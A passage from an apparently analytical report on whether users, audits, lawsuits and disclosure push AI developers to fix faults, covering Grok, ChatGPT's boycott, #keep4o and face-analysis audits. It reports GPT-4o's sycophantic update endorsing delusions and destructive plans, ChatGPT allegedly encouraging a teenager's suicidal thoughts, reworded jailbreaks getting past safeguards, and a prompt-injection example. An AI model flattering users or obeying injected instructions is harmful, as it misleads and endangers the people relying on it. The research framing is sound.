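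The scandal probably brought in some of the new users, since people learned from the coverage what Grok would make. xAI's first response may have brought in others. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying subscribers, but according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the limit seemed to apply only to people who tagged Grok in a post on X. Grok's own app and website still made images for free, which gave anyone who hit the limit on X a reason to download the app.

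Sexual content was already a large part of Grok's appeal. Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) reported that adult uses accounted for "well over half" of its traffic. The estimate comes from two former xAI employees who spoke to The Information (24matins, *Grok*, 2026). It covers erotic stories and role-play as well as images, so we can't infer from it how many people wanted fake nudes of someone they knew.

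New users could hide the departure of old ones, so it matters whether existing Grok users left. Apptopia estimated that 45 percent of Grok's US users stopped using the app in the second quarter of 2025, but only 36 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when the scandal happened. The rate also fell in each quarter in between. Some people may have left in disgust, but too few to stop the rate from falling.

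### Why Grok's downloads then fell

In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that downloads of the Grok app had fallen from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic, another data company. Social Media Today, which summarised the article, suggested that Grok lost some of its audience when X restricted certain functions to paying users.

If users had been punishing xAI for the images, they would probably have started in January or February, when the story was in the news. But Grok's US share stayed at about 15 percent in February and fell to 13.5 percent in March. Downloads were also likely to fall somewhat once the headlines faded, because they measure how many people arrive rather than how many leave.

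A fading spike doesn't explain all of the fall, however. Downloads of 8.3 million a month are about 277,000 a day, little more than half of Apptopia's estimate for late December, although the two companies may count differently. Use of the app also fell. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) cites estimates from the data company Similarweb that Grok's daily app users worldwide dropped from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April.

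The loss of free images fits the timing better. Around 19 March, people without a subscription found they could no longer make images or videos, according to CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury*. Subscribers complained that xAI had cut their quotas by up to 80 percent, and some threatened to cancel or said they had moved to rivals such as OpenAI's video generator, Sora. LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026) reports that xAI attributed the change to user growth. Users on Reddit suspected that deepfakes and lawsuits had prompted it.

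If those users were right, legal pressure made xAI restrict its product, and the restriction then drove users away. But a paywall raises the price as well as making misuse harder, and many people may have left because they could no longer make six-second videos for free. Competition may also have drawn users away, since the number of daily US users of Claude more than doubled in March.

Some dissatisfied users asked for weaker safeguards. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints about Grok on file with the US Federal Trade Commission. Many were about usage limits or the difficulty of cancelling a subscription. One person wanted to make completely explicit deepfakes. Another, who used Grok for creative writing, objected that it refused to write a kidnapping scene and lectured them on morality. A few complained of the opposite problem,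 including one who said Grok had shown them, unprompted, a child being harmed. People who write to a regulator aren't typical users, but some of these found the safeguards too strict and others found them too weak, as assumed in the a − b illustration.

### The ChatGPT boycott

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract contained the same limits. Many users were unconvinced. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude.

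The most widely quoted number from the boycott is a 295 percent rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February. Lee (2026) published it for the data company Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The rise is from the previous day, so for every 1,000 people who deleted the app on Friday, 3,950 did so on Saturday. It doesn't measure the share of users who left. For example, if one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295 percent rise means about four in 1,000 deleted it that Saturday.

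Other measures moved less. The app's number of US users fell by 13 percent on Saturday, but Lee found it only 2 percent lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop may have been the usual weekend lull. US visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17 percent lower than a week earlier. Claude's US downloads rose by 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March.

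The protest lasted longer than a weekend. Huang found that uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times their average. ChatGPT had regained its lead in downloads by then, but Claude stayed much closer behind than before. Claude's share of daily US app users rose from about 4 percent in February to 10 percent in March. It was 13.1 percent in April, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), so the new users didn't immediately go back.

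The boycott's part in this is less clear. ChatGPT's share had fallen from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, or about two points a month, before anyone had heard of the contract. It then fell 3.3 points a month, to 38.7 percent in March. The boycott may account for the faster decline, but most of the loss since early 2025 has other causes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) mentions Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses.

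Claude was already growing before the dispute. Its share more than doubled between January and February, helped by Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The Super Bowl ads increased Claude's daily users by 11 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Still, the March jump was so sudden that the Pentagon dispute is the most likely cause of much of it.

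ChatGPT kept growing worldwide and passed a billion monthly users in May. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the "QuitGPT" campaign had mobilised over 1.5 million people. Even if all of them had cancelled, which is unlikely, they would have made up less than 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's monthly users.

The boycott was a protest against OpenAI's conduct. ChatGPT answered questions the same way on Saturday as it had on Friday, and no prober had found anything wrong with it. OpenAI could satisfy the protesters only by changing whom it worked for and on what terms, not by repairing a model. Some had other grievances too. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made to a pro-Trump group.

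Even so, the boycott counts against the prediction that harm to third parties gives users little reason to leave. Few of the people who deleted ChatGPT can have expected an autonomous weapon to be used on them. But their choice was unusually easy, because the same news story named two developers and described what each had done. Everyone who read it could compare the two, whereas readers who learned about Grok's images heard about only one company.

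### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also organise to keep a product that its developer considers less safe. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to it for being too flattering. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, citing a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance as one of the improvements. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

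*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, often as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented having no say, and one wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

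OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

The campaigners' loyalty may have weakened their position. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, and 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o argued that nothing else was as good. No rival could offer these users GPT-4o, so they couldn't threaten to get it elsewhere, as a shopper can with headphones. The percentages are approximate because Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and it couldn't match 23 percent of them to any theme.

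App data also suggest that GPT-4o's retirement drove away fewer people than the Pentagon deal did. In the first four days after the deal, uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, which included the retirement.

Most campaigners wrote about trust, warmth and the quality of the answers rather than asking for flattery, and some of them may have been better off with the old model. But about 8 percent of the posts were mainly about changes to how the model behaved, such as new safety mechanisms or OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to a different model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also cites a researcher who worries that a model that is good at responding to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A developer that found a serious fault in such a model would then face pressure from its most devoted users to keep the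 model available.

### How easily users can switch

Many users already know another assistant they could switch to. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent relied on different ones for different tasks. Apptopia estimates that only about 20 percent use two or more apps, but its figure leaves out people who use a chatbot in a web browser.

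Leaving can still be inconvenient, because a chatbot that remembers past conversations becomes more useful over time. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it remembered he was crazy about birds, whereas "Claude would just think I'm a weirdo". Around the time of the boycott, Anthropic made switching somewhat easier by releasing a feature for importing such memories into Claude.

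People who use several chatbots can respond to bad news about one without deleting it. A user who hears that ChatGPT invents legal cases might take legal questions to Claude and keep ChatGPT for recipes. She would use ChatGPT less, but OpenAI might lose no revenue, and uninstall figures would not show the change.

Using several chatbots also makes it easier to get around safeguards. In Zou's survey, about 20 percent of users had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2 percent called it their main assistant. Someone can use a strict chatbot for work and a laxer one for requests the first refuses. The strict developer then loses little by keeping its safeguards, even though weaker safeguards attract users to the other chatbot.

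Apptopia found that half of light users stop using AI apps altogether in any given month, while almost no heavy users do. Light users matter least to a developer's income, and their turnover makes it hard to detect a few extra departures after a scandal. A heavy user who is angry with one developer will probably take her business to a competitor instead of giving up AI.

### What users would pay for

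Since people leave for many reasons at once, researchers also ask them to choose between imaginary products. Zou gave each participant six pairs of AI subscription plans. The plans differed in price and in whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether the answers included sponsored content. From the choices people made, Zou calculated how much more per month they would pay to avoid each feature:

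| Feature to avoid | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Staff reading conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping staff out rose to $15.24. People therefore seem willing to pay for protection, at least when a survey shows them how two plans differ and the money is hypothetical. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

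Ignorance may explain part of that gap. About 60 percent of the participants didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats and history deletion, and knowing was linked to a larger increase in use than one extra point of worry on a five-point scale. Zou's data can't rule out that people who care about privacy both look up the policy and use the tools. If knowing the policy does lead people to use the tools, sharing findings could change behaviour even among users who are already concerned.

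Privacy mainly benefits the person who pays for it, so Zou's $11.20 doesn't measure what users would pay to prevent harm to strangers.

People don't always use the assistant they trust most, either. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT. Yet 58 percent of all users had ChatGPT as their main assistant, and 7 percent had Claude. This is partly because people seem to learn to trust Claude by using it. Of those who had used it, 76 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who had only heard of it. A safer developer may therefore struggle to win over people who have never tried its product, unless something like the Pentagon dispute gives them a reason to try it.

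### Business and government customers

Companies can often switch more easily than individuals. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that four popular apps built on language models each used several models at once. A company that does this can send more of its requests to another developer without cancelling anything. As paying customers, businesses could put a lot of pressure on developers if they cared about safeguards.

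Grok has done badly with institutions. xAI signed an agreement in September 2025 that opened the way for US federal agencies to use it, but few have adopted it, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that Grok was also far behind its rivals among companies. Employers have good reason to avoid a chatbot known for fake nudes. But Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", so buyers may simply have preferred better products.

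Anthropic has done much better. A survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found that the company held about a third of the business market, ahead of OpenAI with a quarter (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Claude's popularity for coding is at least as plausible an explanation as its safeguards. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks.

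The Pentagon, the only large customer to explain publicly why it was leaving, wanted fewer restrictions. Its contract, worth up to $200 million, passed from Anthropic to OpenAI, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose by 28 percent on the day Anthropic lost the contract and by another 25 percent the day after.

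## Do developers repair what users make public?

User pressure can work before anyone stops using the product. The strongest evidence is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of users posting examples of its flattery.

### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT began praising almost any idea users put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

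OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and thanked the people who had "spoken up". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it gave more detail about its mistakes.

Part of the problem came from users' ratings. During training, the model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main score, which had limited flattery.

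None of the checks OpenAI required before a release measured flattery. The company ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The group seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

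Users therefore helped cause the fault as well as end it. Someone rating a single answer may well reward praise for her own business plan, but she can see that the praise is absurd when a stranger posts a screenshot of ChatGPT admiring a terrible one. OpenAI probably learned something from the posts that millions of ratings had hidden. That is a stronger role for shared findings than they have in the price models, where a shop already knows its own prices.

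It is less clear that users disciplined OpenAI. Neither account mentions lost customers, and the A/B test had given the company no reason to expect any. OpenAI did promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, so it may have worried that people would tire of flattery. Criticism from its peers may also have embarrassed it, since VentureBeat reports that former executives and AI experts had joined the complaints. The press was interested too. Willison (2025) wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 30 April, when the rollback was already complete, that several journalists had contacted him about the story. Some journalists may have contacted OpenAI earlier.

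The repair was also unusually easy because OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could remove the fault without working out the cause. Flattery already present in the older version remained. To reduce that, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before each release and to let problems such as flattery or invented facts block a release even if users in an A/B test liked the model. When it released GPT-5 that August, it published test results showing less flattery than in GPT-4o. The posts therefore seem to have contributed to a general repair as well as a quick one, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk internally before the update.

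### Companies that an audit named

A study of face-analysis software comes closer to an experiment because it compares companies that researchers had publicly criticized with companies they hadn't. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, could tell men from women in photographs. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru privately sent each company the results in December 2017, without naming the other two, and published all the names in February 2018.

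Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference between a product's error rates for the group it got wrong most often and the group it got wrong least often:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
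|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

All three companies the audit named released new versions within about six months of the private warning. In 2018, two companies it had not named performed about the same as the named ones had before the audit. Amazon's product, one of those two, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

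Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Later events make that less likely to fully explain Amazon's result. After Raji and Buolamwini's re-test named Amazon, the company released a new version. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Amazon's gap was 0.5 points and Microsoft's was 0.25, while Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. The celebrity photographs may have been easier than those in the first audit, but Clarifai's result shows that they weren't easy for every product.

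The first audit therefore seems to have done little to improve products from companies it didn't name. Kairos knew about the audit, and its chief executive had written publicly about the problem, yet its product still had a large gap six months after publication. Buyers of face-analysis software knew that Microsoft had improved, but they had no published figure for Amazon to compare it with until the re-test. Similarly, many posts about a fault in ChatGPT may lead OpenAI to repair it while a less popular chatbot keeps the same fault.

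Naming several companies together may have helped. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that each company felt pressure to keep up once it knew its rivals' results were public too. The improvement was also good for business because the products made fewer mistakes overall, not only with the groups they had served worst. A developer has less to gain from a safeguard that protects other people but annoys its paying customers.

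### Repairing only what the test measured

Raji, Gebru and colleagues also tested tasks that the earlier audits had not covered. Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed their gaps in telling men from women, but their products were about 29 points less accurate at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for the group with the best results. The researchers suggest that outside audits may lead companies to improve their products only on the tasks that the audits cover.

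The age results can't prove this, because nobody had measured the gap in age estimates before the first audit, and age may be harder to judge. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11 points, but its product was right only 55 percent of the time overall. Still, if Microsoft and Amazon had looked for similar faults across all their products, they would probably have found the one in their age estimates.

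A company can also choose how to measure its own repair. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5 percent of darker-skinned women, but the re-test found 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, whereas the re-test counted every answer. A customer who read only IBM's figure would have thought the fault was almost gone.

Developers tend to repair jailbreaks even more narrowly. In late 2023, for example, a safeguard on GPT-3.5 seemed to stop old prompts but let many reworded ones through. An auditor can repeat the same test a year later and publish a comparable number. People who share jailbreaks on a forum rarely do this, so a developer can satisfy most readers by blocking the version they saw. The companies in the face-analysis case probably made better repairs because they expected someone to check.

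### What software security adds

For more than 20 years, researchers have studied how publicity affects repairs to ordinary software. Many people who find security flaws now practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it only after allowing time for a repair, commonly 90 days. Some used to publish at once, so economists could compare how fast companies repaired published flaws and privately reported ones.

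Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a software patch at any given moment. A 2016 blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalyzed data they had released, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to repair. This simple comparison can hide the effect of publication because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies repair those first.

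The blog post concludes that, after allowing for severity and other differences, patches for privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer. However, that conclusion seems to be backwards. The analysis uses a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to appear on a given day if none has appeared yet. A higher number means a faster patch, and the number is higher for private reports. Unless the post mislabels its variable, it found that companies repaired privately reported flaws faster. The post also describes its model as very poor, so its result is weak evidence for or against the original estimate.

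Companies may hurry to repair flaws partly because public reports of them lower share prices. Telang and Wattal, in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a software company lost an average of about 0.6 percent of its market value, or $860 million, each time someone announced a flaw in its software. The loss was greater if the flaw was severe or the company had no patch ready when the flaw became public. The loss was no greater when an outsider had found the flaw than when the company had found it itself.

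A company can therefore lose market value over a flaw before any customer leaves. Investors may have expected customers to leave, but they may also have expected lawsuits or expensive repairs, so the fall in share price doesn't measure users' power. This pressure was also weaker for OpenAI in 2025, because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

Deadlines seem to matter as well. The Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for flaws, reports them to the companies responsible, and allows 120 days for a repair. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 1,417 of its notices. For the flaws that companies repaired, the median time from report to patch was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, even though the number of flaws disclosed across the industry more than doubled in 2026.

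Those medians are so close to the deadline that many companies may be working to it. But with a median of 119 days, almost half the repairs took longer, and the figures leave out flaws that nobody repaired. Google's Chrome browser repaired flaws that outsiders reported much faster than a 120-day deadline can explain, with a median of 50 days in 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

Whether a company repairs a flaw at all seems to depend partly on how the report arrives. Lbath and colleagues compared several programs that look for flaws in other organizations' software:

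| Program | Reports sent | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero, selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Anthropic, reports that an outside firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 25% |
| XBOW, reports in bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, reports it sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The comparison is rough, because the programs found flaws of different severity in different software, and some of the reports were much newer than others. Project Zero is also known for publishing flaws when its deadline passes, so its high rate may be due as much to the threat of publicity as to the quality of its reports. Still, somebody has to read each report and confirm the flaw is real, and a few thousand reports can overwhelm a small team.

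Shared jailbreaks look more like the reports that arrive in bulk, because they are numerous and repetitive and come without a proposed repair. A developer that can't investigate them all might reasonably start with those that attracted the most attention, but this would put ridiculous failures ahead of serious ones. It can also use its own models to sort them, as large software companies increasingly do with flaws in their code.

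Developers can update chatbots faster than most software. OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone overnight, whereas a business may take more than six months to install a patch on 90 percent of its machines. But software patches usually remove the flaw they target. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security repairs in which about 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely. Chatbot developers have no comparably reliable way to remove a jailbreak, because users can phrase the same request in countless ways.

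### A flaw that users had not heard about

To isolate the effect of publicity, we also need to know what AI developers do about faults that users haven't discovered. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) show that someone who can watch a user's internet traffic, such as a person running a café's wifi, can often guess the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted data. The two Microsoft researchers began telling AI providers about this fault in June 2025. They say they told 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11, so they may have contacted fewer.

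OpenAI and xAI repaired the flaw in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts. Some other providers declined, giving various reasons, and several never replied to repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or published their findings in November.

The four companies acted while hardly any users could have known about the flaw. They may have wanted to protect users' privacy, or to have a repair ready before the researchers published. If they were worried about publication, users influenced them before hearing of the flaw. The providers that refused presumably also knew the findings would become public, but that didn't worry them enough to change their minds.

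OpenAI took about two months to repair this flaw and less than a week to withdraw the flattering update. Publicity could explain some of the difference, but so could the work involved, since restoring an old model is easier than changing how a service sends data. Users also notice bizarre praise at once but don't notice when someone is watching their traffic.

Publication also did little to help users choose a provider, because McDonald and Bar Or's record of the replies names the companies that made repairs but not the ones that refused. The face-analysis audit, by contrast, had named every company it tested and given each company's error rates.

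### Protests, lawsuits and regulators

The makers of face-analysis software went much further in June 2020, during the protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until the country had a federal law on the technology. Police departments wanted to buy, but the companies turned them away because the products might harm other people. The pressure therefore came from protesters, campaigners and perhaps staff rather than from buyers comparing products.

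For chatbots, the clearest example of pressure from outside the market is *Raine v. OpenAI*. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. On the day they sued, it said it would soon introduce parental controls, and it released them on 29 September. Parents could link their account to their child's, set hours when the child couldn't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

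Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. The rollback that users won returned everyone to an older version of the same model, so it did nothing about the behavior his parents described. Users couldn't have warned each other about that behavior as they did about the flattery, because his conversations were private and his parents found them only after he died. A lawsuit can reveal faults that nobody would post for others to laugh at, and its cost to the developer doesn't depend on whether any user leaves.

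The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced OpenAI but doesn't prove that it caused the change. OpenAI had probably been considering parental controls already, since a company is unlikely to invent them in a single day. In May, almost four months before it announced the controls, OpenAI acknowledged in its second account of the flattery that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that its research on emotional reliance did not yet affect release decisions. The lawsuit may have turned an existing plan into a public promise with a date.

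On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who use chatbots as companions. OpenAI had already promised the controls, so the order can't have prompted that promise, but it may have affected what OpenAI released at the end of the month. The order also covered companies that the Raines hadn't sued. A regulator can therefore put pressure on a whole industry at once, which the first face-analysis audit does not seem to have done.

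Parental controls are a fairly narrow repair, since they help only families that set them up and do nothing for vulnerable adults. OpenAI made a broader change around the same time, when it began moving sensitive conversations to models it considered better at handling them. Some of the campaigners for GPT-4o objected to this practice.

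## Can developers and platforms restrict or redirect what users share?

A shop can hardly stop its customers from telling their friends what it charges. It has to show the price to make a sale, and anyone who doubts what they hear can walk in and check. Chatbot developers have more ways to limit what users find out and share. They can forbid testing in their terms of use, suspend the accounts of people who test anyway, or pay testers to report faults privately. The websites where people post their findings can also remove posts or close whole forums.

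Developers may want less publicity for commercial reasons, just as sellers in Atayev and Janssen's simulation sometimes preferred news to spread more slowly. They also have a safety reason, because a published jailbreak can help a fraudster, unlike a published price, which harms at most the shop. A rule against jailbreaking serves both purposes, so we can't infer a developer's motive from the rule alone.

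### Terms of use and suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. It found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, prohibited jailbreaking even by people who wanted to make the systems safer. The leading chatbots also required an account, so a tester who lost hers could no longer check the system. Other people couldn't see for themselves what it had told her, because it showed its answers only to the person who asked.

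Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people for research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they described one case at Midjourney, the image-generator company that had suspended accounts most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had helped show that the generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, which cost Southen hundreds of dollars. Its bans on credit cards and email addresses made new accounts hard to open.

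In its terms, Midjourney also threatened legal action against users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money as a result: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Only three of the seven companies, including Midjourney, seemed to let users appeal a suspension.

A few account suspensions can discourage many other researchers, who need their accounts for other work. Longpre and colleagues describe people who chose milder tests to avoid trouble, for example by studying text instead of disturbing images. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they were allowed to publish. Most of the research focused on OpenAI, which often enforced its rules loosely, and on Meta, whose Llama models people could download and test without an account. The public therefore learned more about those two companies than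 about their rivals, which makes it harder for users to compare developers.

This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who wanted the companies to change their rules. It can't show how common suspensions were. It may also understate how many people the rules discouraged, as the authors acknowledge, because they didn't hear from researchers who had avoided the subject.

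Terms of use probably deter careful researchers more than casual probers. Hardly anyone reads such terms, as Bakos and colleagues found with software licenses, so most people who try to get past a chatbot's refusal probably don't know that the developer forbids it. A university researcher who publishes under her own name has more to lose than they do, while a fraudster who loses an account can try to open another. Strict enforcement could therefore reduce the number of reliable tests while leaving almost as many jailbreaks in circulation.

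### Bans by Reddit and X

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its main forum for sharing jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb put membership at more than 229,000, up from about 13,500 in 2023. After the ban, visitors saw only a notice that the community had broken Reddit's Rule 8, which usually covers interference with normal use of the site. A user cited by PiunikaWeb said Reddit gave members no warning.

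It isn't obvious why the rule applied, since the forum's members were trying to bypass chatbots' safeguards, not disrupt Reddit. Some people speculated that the prompts might affect Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb also reports that GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks, and suggests a "coordinated effort" by the platforms. But it offers no evidence that they worked together or that an AI company asked for the ban. Each platform had its own reasons to avoid hosting instructions for misuse.

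Many of the forum's members moved to Discord, and some began putting their prompts on decentralized platforms, which no single company can shut down. Someone who knows where to look can still find jailbreaks there, but a curious user or a journalist is less likely to come across them. The ban may also have made jailbreaks harder for developers to find, since their staff could read the public forum. A jailbreak that circulates only in private groups reaches fewer people but may keep working for longer.

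X changed its rules at about the same time. PiunikaWeb reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, noticed new terms that forbade "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. Users who broke this rule could lose their accounts. X's summary of the changes, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but not jailbreaks, so users who read only the summary might have missed the new rule. The summary also states that users are responsible for their prompts and the outputs they obtain.

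These terms deserve more attention than Reddit's rule because Elon Musk controls both X and Grok. They took effect on 15 January 2026, six days after xAI limited Grok's image generation in response to the scandal over fake nudes. A user who reworded requests on X to test the new limits could have broken the rules. People might also have hesitated to post their results on X, where much of the scandal had taken place.

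X changed its terms again in October 2026. *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) makes users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf, and restates that they give up the right to join a class action against X where the law allows. This waiver makes it harder for users to share the cost of a lawsuit over a fault that harmed each of them only slightly. But the terms are an agreement between X and its users, so they shouldn't bind someone who has never had an account and whose photograph Grok has altered.

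### Paying for private reports

Developers can also give people a better reason to report a fault than to post it. Many software companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 companies that sell AI products handled such reports up to August 2025. The companies came from product lists published by the research firm Gartner and included makers of apps and data tools as well as developers of large models.

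About 40 percent of the companies paid for reports of flaws, and another 16 percent accepted reports without paying. A further 8 percent gave only a contact address, and 36 percent had no public way to report a flaw. Among developers of AI models, only 8 percent lacked one.

Most of these policies were about ordinary software flaws. Just 18 percent of the companies mentioned AI flaws, and many of those accepted only certain kinds. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type:

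| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model or its design | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection means slipping instructions into what an AI system reads. For example, an attacker might hide text in an email that makes a user's AI assistant forward her private messages. Companies usually accept reports of this kind of flaw, perhaps because it can harm their own customers. They also want to know if someone can copy a model that cost them a lot to develop.

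Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". One person's jailbreak doesn't change what the chatbot tells anyone else, but its output can still harm other people, such as a pensioner who receives a scam letter that a fraudster wrote in that session. Google also said that preventing jailbreaks completely might be impossible, and it had a separate program for reports of abuse.

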